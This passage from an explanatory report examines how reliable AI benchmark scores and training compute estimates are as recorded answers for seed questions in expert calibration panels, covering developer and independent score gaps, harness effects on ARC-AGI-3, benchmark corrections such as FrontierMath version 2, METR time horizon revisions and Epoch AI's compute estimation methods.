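| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
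| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by its own standard error. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points is 0.55 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.59. None of the eight p-values was below 0.3, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

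The test could easily miss a modest exaggeration, though. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, which means 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1. The standard errors also include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones, which makes real gaps harder to detect. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the reported scores are 1.1 points higher on average. This difference could still be chance, and it is small compared with the sampling range of a single score.

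The comparison also covers only one simple benchmark and one model per developer, the best performer that Epoch AI had tested. Its result does not hold for every model, even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. A developer's score is therefore safe to use as the recorded answer only if an independent rerun of the same model produces a similar score.

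### One model, two scores

The largest disagreements concern harder tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, but the released model solved only about 10% in independent runs. Sampling error on a few hundred problems is only two or three points, too little to explain the gap. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. It scored 32% in OpenAI's test, which let it use Python, and 11% in Epoch AI's.

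The question "What did o3 score on FrontierMath?" has two defensible answers, one about two and a half times the other. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got the higher score by using a stronger scaffold, more computing time for each problem or a different selection of problems. In OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini, the model reasoned for much longer than users of the public version could have it do, and it used that reasoning to catch many of its own mistakes. Mathematicians later found errors in the benchmark itself, which is a separate problem.

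ARC-AGI-3 has two official scores for the same model. The test consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, and the score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize runs the test with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness uses features provided by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

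In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the adapted setup, but it scored 70.3% with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports an even larger gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapted setup and 49.8% with the standard one. The setup also affects the ranking, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, almost 11 points ahead of Astra.

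OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled the company, so it examined some of the model's games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official result for the same model was 7.8%, so the score also depends on the choice of games.

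According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, ARC Prize was publishing scores both with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard setup and 99.9% for the adapted one. ARC Prize uses the first to show how models compare under equal conditions and the second to show how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it.

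Reasoning effort also matters, but only on the standard setup. Astra scored 17.5% there at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, whereas its adapted scores were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9%. Articles such as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew wider attention to the standard score. An expert who remembered the announcement could confidently answer 99.9% to a seed question whose recorded answer was 62.7%. The expert would then be scored as poor at judging uncertainty, although the fault lay in the question.

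### Which scores make firm answers

A score on a simple question-and-answer test gives a seed question a firm answer if the developer and an independent evaluator report roughly the same score. Questions about other scores need more detail.

| Kind of score | What the question should specify | Answer uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test, with a developer's score and an independent rerun that agree | Model and benchmark | Sampling error, about 4 points either way for 85% on 198 questions |
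| Simple test that only the developer has run | That the developer reported the score, and any settings it published | None for the reported figure |
| Agentic test, or any test with conflicting scores | Type of evaluator, scaffold, interface, reasoning effort, hardware limits and tasks counted | None for the run described |

Describing the test setup in a seed question takes two or three sentences and gives the question a single number as its answer. If the organiser leaves the setup out, the answer has to be recorded as a wide range. For GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that range would run from about 70% to 100%. Most sensible estimates would fall inside it, so the organiser could not tell which of an expert's four bins contained the answer.

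If the target questions concern AI agents, the gap between two setups may be a better seed than either score. An organiser could describe both ARC-AGI-3 setups and ask how many points higher GPT-6 Astra scored on the adapted one at maximum reasoning effort. The answer is 35.9 points, with an adapted score of 98.6%. An expert who remembers only the 99.9% score still has to think about how much an agent loses when it forgets its earlier reasoning.

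For a panel on general model capabilities, Grok 4's score on GPQA Diamond is a safer choice. Its standard error is the smallest among the eight models that Epoch AI compared, and the two scores differ by only half a point. The 90% range is 87.0 ± 1.645 × 2.0, or 83.7% to 90.3%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What percentage of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond does Grok 4 answer correctly, if the prompt asks it to reason first and gives no worked examples? |
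| Recorded answer | 87.0 |
| Quantity and unit | Share of questions answered correctly, in per cent |
| Exact model or population | Grok 4, from the company xAI; not Grok 4 Heavy |
| Who measured it | Epoch AI, in its own test |
| Source page | Epoch AI's comparison of reported and independent GPQA Diamond scores |
| Vintage | The table as it stood on the day the organiser saved it |
| Tie-break rule | Use Epoch AI's score, not the 87.5% that xAI reported |
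| Answer uncertainty | 83.7–90.3% (90% range) |

The tie-break rule will rarely affect the scoring, because 87.0% and 87.5% fall into different bins only if one of an expert's percentiles lies between them.

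## Benchmark scores that were later corrected

A recorded answer that was correct when the organisers wrote it down can be wrong by the time they score the panel. The people who run a benchmark may repair faulty questions, change which tasks it contains, or change how they calculate scores from the same test results. These changes do not affect what the AI model can do, but they can move its published score by far more than the sampling error in the seed record.

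### FrontierMath version 2

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are at research level. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems, 123 in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It dropped another 12, five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. The 147 faulty problems made up 42% of the original set.

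Early human reviews estimated that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems were faulty, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). After an AI-assisted review, a notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* raised the estimate to about a third, and the final figure was higher. An organiser who had relied on the early reviews to set the uncertainty range for a seed question's answer would have made it much too narrow.

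The table shows that scores for four systems rose sharply between the original version and version 2. The original scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published when the models launched, and the one for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Digital Applied took most of the version 2 scores from LM Council, a website that collects benchmark results.

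| System | Part of the test | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4 | 87.7 | +35.3 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48 | 75.6 | +27.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4 | 72.5 | +37.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 31 | 46 | +15 |

The runs also differed in other ways. Google's system had no compute limit in its version 1 run, while other models had one, and Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual connection kept timing out. Still, the faulty problems can explain most of the change in scores. If a model almost never matches a wrong reference answer, its old score should be roughly its new score multiplied by the share of sound problems, which was 57% in Tiers 1–3 and 62% in Tier 4. This predicts old scores of 50% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 47% for Google's system and 29% for GPT-5.2 Pro, all within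 about two points of the actual scores. The prediction for GPT-5.5 is 45%, about ten points too high, which is within the sampling error of a test with so few problems.

The rule is only approximate, because models do not always lose the point on a faulty problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose statement contained an error. Several models had correctly answered the problem as misstated.

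For a seed question, it matters whether the corrected score falls within the original score's uncertainty range. GPT-5.5's version 1 score on Tier 4 was 35.4%, based on 48 unpublished problems, which gave a standard error of 6.9 points and a 90% range of about 24% to 47%. The range was calculated correctly, but the version 2 score was 25 points above the top of that range because sampling error doesn't account for wrong reference answers.

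Rankings were more stable. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes them as similar, and the three systems with both Tier 4 scores kept their order. But the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.2 Pro by about 4 points on version 1 and about 26 on version 2, while its distance behind Google's system shrank from about 13 points to 3. A seed question about the difference between two models' scores is therefore no safer than one about a single score.

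Version 2 scores also differ between sources. Digital Applied gives GPT-5.5 72.5% on Tier 4, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI's newsletter puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 87%, whereas LM Council has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.7 points, much less than the standard error of either score. Fable 5's lead on Tier 4, where it scored 88%, is clearer.

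"Version 1" is also too vague for a seed record. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. The other had an error in its problem statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%. One problem is worth about 2 points on Tier 4, enough to move a score into a different one of an expert's bins. The record should therefore give the full version number, such as 1.1.4, as well as the date.

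### Audits of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and judged 59.4% of those 138 to be flawed. It later examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 tasks, and found about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified comes from an audit of tasks that models often failed, so it doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified is twice as faulty as SWE-bench Pro. Faulty tasks are one of the main reasons for failure, since even a very good model will repeatedly fail a task if its test rejects solutions that work.

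An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks are flawed, and models often fail 82 of those but only 56 of the 400 sound ones. An auditor who collects the failures gets 138 tasks, of which 82, or 59.4%, are flawed, although the rate for the whole benchmark is 20%. The real rate is unknown, but OpenAI's result implies about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks are all sound and more if they are not. The 30% figure for SWE-bench Pro covers all 731 tasks, so it can serve as an estimate for that whole benchmark.

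The organisers cannot calculate a corrected score from the number of broken tasks alone. Suppose an agent solves 60% of a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken. If it failed every broken task, it solved 60 of every 70 sound ones, or 86%. If it passed every broken task, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or it had seen the official solutions in training, it solved only 30 of every 70 sound ones, or 43%. Most experts' estimates would fall between 43% and 86%, so the range would barely help the organisers judge them. Until someone reruns the agent on repaired tasks, the organisers can use a SWE-bench score only for a question about what a named evaluator reported.

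Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, has a corrected edition called HLE-Verified. Researchers checked the questions and revised faulty ones, and the models they tested scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher than on the original. By comparison, a score of 40% on 2,500 questions has a 90% sampling range of only 1.6 points either way. A large benchmark can therefore have little sampling error while faulty reference answers bias every score. Because the 7 to 10 points is an average across models, the organisers can't correct an old score by adding it. They need a result for the same model on the corrected questions.

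### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, looks like a measurement in minutes, but METR calculates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which sets the success rate at 50%, the researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, many of them in software. They then ran each model on the tasks and assumed that its chance of success falls as the human time rises:

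P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls each time task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. The horizon therefore depends on the tasks, the estimates of human time and the fitting procedure.

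METR revised its time horizon estimates in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1. It added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The estimates for older and newer models moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −58% |
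| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | +55% |

METR's original 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 was roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, which includes the new estimate of just over 3.5 hours. An organiser who had recorded the interval along with the original estimate would have been protected from the revision. However, people often repeat only the estimate. In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, opened with the example of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR published its revision later that month.

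Growth rates are even less stable than the individual estimates. In the original figures, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 1106, released 21 months earlier, so the horizon doubled about every five months. In the new figures the ratio is 59, and the doubling time falls to about three and a half months. This comparison uses only two models, but according to the LessWrong post, METR's estimates also now imply much faster progress, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. The answer to a seed question about the growth rate could therefore have changed substantially even though GPT-5's estimate stayed inside its interval.

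In March 2026, METR corrected the regularisation in its fit. Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values, which is useful when a model has few failures from which to estimate the slope. It can greatly change the estimated horizons of strong models, because their 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks. For example, if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula puts its horizon at about 298 minutes with a slope β of 0.6, but 410 minutes with a slope of 0.5. A penalty that flattens the curve slightly can therefore add almost two hours to the estimate, even if the tasks and the model's results stay the same.

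The estimates are also sensitive to leaving out public tasks, whose solutions may have been in a model's training data. In the same example, suppose that without those tasks the model's success rate on one-hour tasks falls from 80% to 75%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon then drops by 28%, from 298 minutes to 213.

The latest models' 50% points are the hardest to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure. An older model makes a better seed than the newest one because its 50% point falls among tasks that METR has actually timed. But an older model's estimate can still be revised, as GPT-4 1106's was.

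### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it inherits their revisions and adds some of its own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. A question about GPT-5's ECI would therefore test only whether the expert knows this convention.

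Epoch AI estimates ECI scores jointly, so a model's score can change when it adds results for other models or benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 soon after its release in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. By September, Epoch AI's table of record-setting models listed it at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. The old score was now at the bottom of the range, although Epoch AI had not yet changed its method.

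That change came on 4 November 2026, when Epoch AI replaced its frequentist method with a Bayesian one. The new method produces a probability distribution for each unknown instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the score and the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores moved by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is small compared with GPT-5.5 Pro's range of 6 points, though some individual models may have moved more than the average.

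The published range suits a seed record because it has the same percentiles that the experts give. Using the new method, Epoch AI also estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Only the second comparison is certain enough to support a question about which model is better.

The range does not cover every choice in the method. Tim H (2026) pointed to one such choice on 17 November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9% before fitting. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178. With a cut-off of 99%, it would be about 167. Other benchmarks also affect the final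 estimate, so a model's ECI would move by less than 11 points. The cut-off matters more as models reach perfect scores on more tests, and it matters most for the leading models.

Forecasting platforms have had to write rules for such changes. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person resolving the question may adjust them to keep them comparable. This is reasonable for a prediction market, but a seed question should not leave room for judgement after the experts have answered. The organisers can prevent this by choosing in advance which date's data to use and saving the page on that date.

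### Which vintage to use

The right vintage depends on why the figure changed.

| What changed | Examples | Vintage for the seed | Answer uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions or answers | FrontierMath version 2, HLE-Verified | The corrected version | Sampling error on the corrected test |
| The mix of tasks | METR's January 2026 revision | The version that the target questions use | The published interval, widened if necessary to include the earlier estimate |
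| The statistical model | METR's March 2026 fix, the ECI's November 2026 change | The newest fit, saved before the panel answers | The published interval, widened if another defensible fit falls outside it |

After a dataset is corrected, the old score is a worse measurement than the new one. GPT-5.5's score doubled in June 2026 because the questions were corrected, not because the model had improved at research mathematics. An expert whose range was centred on 70% in May was closer to the model's real ability than the uncorrected score was. If nobody has rerun a model on the corrected questions, the organisers should choose another model.

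A new task mix is a different case because both versions can be valid measurements of different things. A model may do relatively well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and no single selection of tasks is the correct one. The seeds and the targets should therefore refer to the same selection. If the panel is to forecast time horizons under Time Horizon 1.1, a seed based on the original tasks would test its members on a slightly different quantity. METR's revision also removed flawed tasks, which is a reason to prefer the newer version when the targets do not specify one.

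When a new statistical model has changed a score, the organisers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about the underlying results. The share of one-hour tasks that a model completed does not depend on regularisation, and a score on one benchmark does not depend on how Epoch AI combines it with others. If the panel needs the fitted quantity, the newest fit is usually the best choice, since METR's fix removed an error and Epoch AI's new method gives better-justified ranges. The organisers should save the interval with the estimate.

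The three rules don't apply to questions about what a source reported. OpenAI reported a score of 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 when it launched the model, and no later correction can change what it reported then. Such a question must state the benchmark version and the launch date. Otherwise, an expert who knows the corrected scores will answer with the corrected figure and receive a lower calibration score.

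More corrections are likely because Epoch AI has begun a programme of benchmark audits, which *The Epoch Brief* announced in October (Stewart, 2026). The organisers should read each benchmark's changelog just before the panel meets and again before they calculate scores. They should also avoid taking several seeds from one benchmark, because a correction like FrontierMath's would raise most of the answers at once.

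## Training compute estimates

Companies that train AI models know how much compute they used but seldom publish the figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* because researchers cannot estimate their compute. The gap is widest among the leading models, as no developer has reported the figure for any of them, and almost none of those from the past year has even a rough outside estimate. Most of the published numbers come from Epoch AI. The best are probably accurate to within about 30%, while others could be wrong by a factor of 30.

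These figures can still be useful seeds, because some forecasting questions concern future compute. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will use at least 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model before June 2027. Its background text cites Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. Past training runs would be domain seeds for a panel on that question, provided the organisers pick models whose compute is well established.

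### Counting operations or chip time

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations when it knows a model's size and the amount of training data. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. The total is therefore six operations per parameter per token:

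training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens count each time they are used in training. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula uses only the 37 billion parameters active for each token. Pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now share, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸. Its figure is higher because it counts the tables that convert words into numbers, which contain almost a third of the model's parameters but require hardly any arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are too small a share to matter.

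If the developer has described the hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the chip time by the speed of the chips:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Peak speed is higher for less precise number formats. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

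Meta published enough detail about its open model Llama 3.1 405B to compare both calculations. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It also reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with utilization of 38–43% during pre-training. An H100's peak speed is 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
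|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The results differ by 16%, probably in part because the chip hours include work that the formula leaves out, such as post-training and restarts after failures. An organiser who did not know the utilization and assumed 30–50% would get 3.3–5.5 × 10²⁵, which contains both results. Few experts would give a 90% range this narrow from general knowledge, so either figure could serve as a recorded answer.

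The unit can cause a larger error than the choice of method. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but Epoch AI counts them as two. A question should state which convention it uses, because an expert who assumes the other one could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Developers of closed models often don't disclose the training data or hardware, but they do publish benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across the available benchmarks.

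Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the rest. In one test it left out all three Llama 3 models at once.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
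| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That range is uncertain because it is based on only seven results from three developers. The tested models are also open, while the method is mainly used for closed models, whose training methods may differ more.

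If a developer improves training so that a model scores higher with the same number of operations, the method overestimates the model's compute, as may have happened with DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. For the same reason, it did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the other models it estimated this way.

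Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, further weakens the link between compute and scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to figures from Kaplan's article in 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o1 but scored only 137. A curve of score against compute would therefore rank o1 above GPT-4.5, although o1's extra capability came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1.

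Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can also make seeds less independent of each other. Suppose one seed asks for GPT-4o's score on a benchmark and another asks for its training compute, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. An unusually high score would raise both answers. Shared drivers like this make Calleo's seeds less informative than their number suggests. Epoch AI tells researchers to leave such estimates out of studies of how benchmarks relate to compute. Organisers should exclude them too, and can find them using the database's field for the estimation method.

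### Confidence labels

Epoch AI's database labels each model with one of three 90% ranges, according to how much of the estimate rests on assumptions.

| Label | 90% range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | From one third of the estimate to 3 times | The developer reported the details, or only the utilization is missing |
| Likely | From one tenth to 10 times | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format |
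| Speculative | From 1/31 to 31 times | Training time and hardware are mostly informed guesses |

Epoch AI's margins of error for training compute estimates are factors of about 3, 10 and 30. Its example of a "Likely" estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one chip. The developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

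The confidence labels are too coarse to copy into a seed record. For Llama 3.1 405B, even "Confident" would mean a range from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, although the two calculations differ by only 16%. A label also describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-known compute but a dataset of uncertain size can have a low-confidence label.

Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels: "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". The list labels GPT-4 "Low-precision", but the database documentation uses it as the example of "Speculative". Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also "Low-precision" on the list, but its stated range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a factor of about three each way, which would count as "Confident" under the documentation's definitions. The organisers should work out their own range from the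 evidence for each model.

### Famous models with weak figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is based on secondhand reports. In 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published leaked figures that put the run at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a peak speed of 312 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip and 30–50% utilization, this gives 1.8–3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation is fairly precise if the leak was accurate, but the leak cannot be independently checked.

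The "Speculative" range for GPT-4 runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of this range is hard to believe, because it is roughly what Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model. The GPT-4 estimate also affects other entries. The developers of Inflection-2.5 said they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. If the leak about GPT-4 was wrong, seeds on both models could be wrong in the same direction.

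Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI used evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). At 40% utilization, values in the middle of both ranges give about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the listed figure. Even the lowest values give 1.2 × 10²⁶, almost twice the listed figure.

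The cost evidence also suggests a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts GPT-4.5's training cost slightly below Grok 4's cost of about $500 million, though its worked example uses only about $200 million. The hardware estimate is probably closer to the truth, since the benchmark method underestimates the compute of any model that gained little from it. GPT-4.5's training compute should not be used as a seed question until Epoch AI or OpenAI settles the figure.

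The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on public statements from xAI that were "often vague". At the peak speed used above for Llama, reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57% utilization, which is above Epoch AI's typical range. Utilization of 30–50% would give 2.6–4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A faster number format for part of the training could explain the difference. The estimate for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is so close to Grok 4's that a question about which model used more compute would have no reliable answer.

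Developers have sometimes corrected outsiders' figures. Willison (2025) quotes a note that the business professor Ethan Mollick added to an article after Anthropic contacted him. Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used that cost to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A similar correction followed in December 2026. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs as an outsider, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a reply to backslashN, he considered a figure four times lower, which would mean half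 as many chips and a slower number format. Outsiders could not have observed either difference directly.

McCandlish's statement is good evidence against high estimates, but it gives only an upper limit and covers "most" models without naming them. A question that asks for percentiles needs a recorded number for a particular model, so the statement can't be used as the answer.

### What counts as training compute

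GPT-5 shows how much the definition matters. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas compute had increased roughly a hundredfold between earlier GPT generations. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could replace much of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieved the same performance as previously spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, reducing the total by a factor of about nine.

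GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 if the count includes experiments. Epoch AI bases this on OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The answer to "How many times as much compute did GPT-5 take as GPT-4.5?" is below one for the final run and probably above one for all the research. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that including experiments makes a company's total four to ten times larger, but it is unclear what share of those experiments belongs to any one model.

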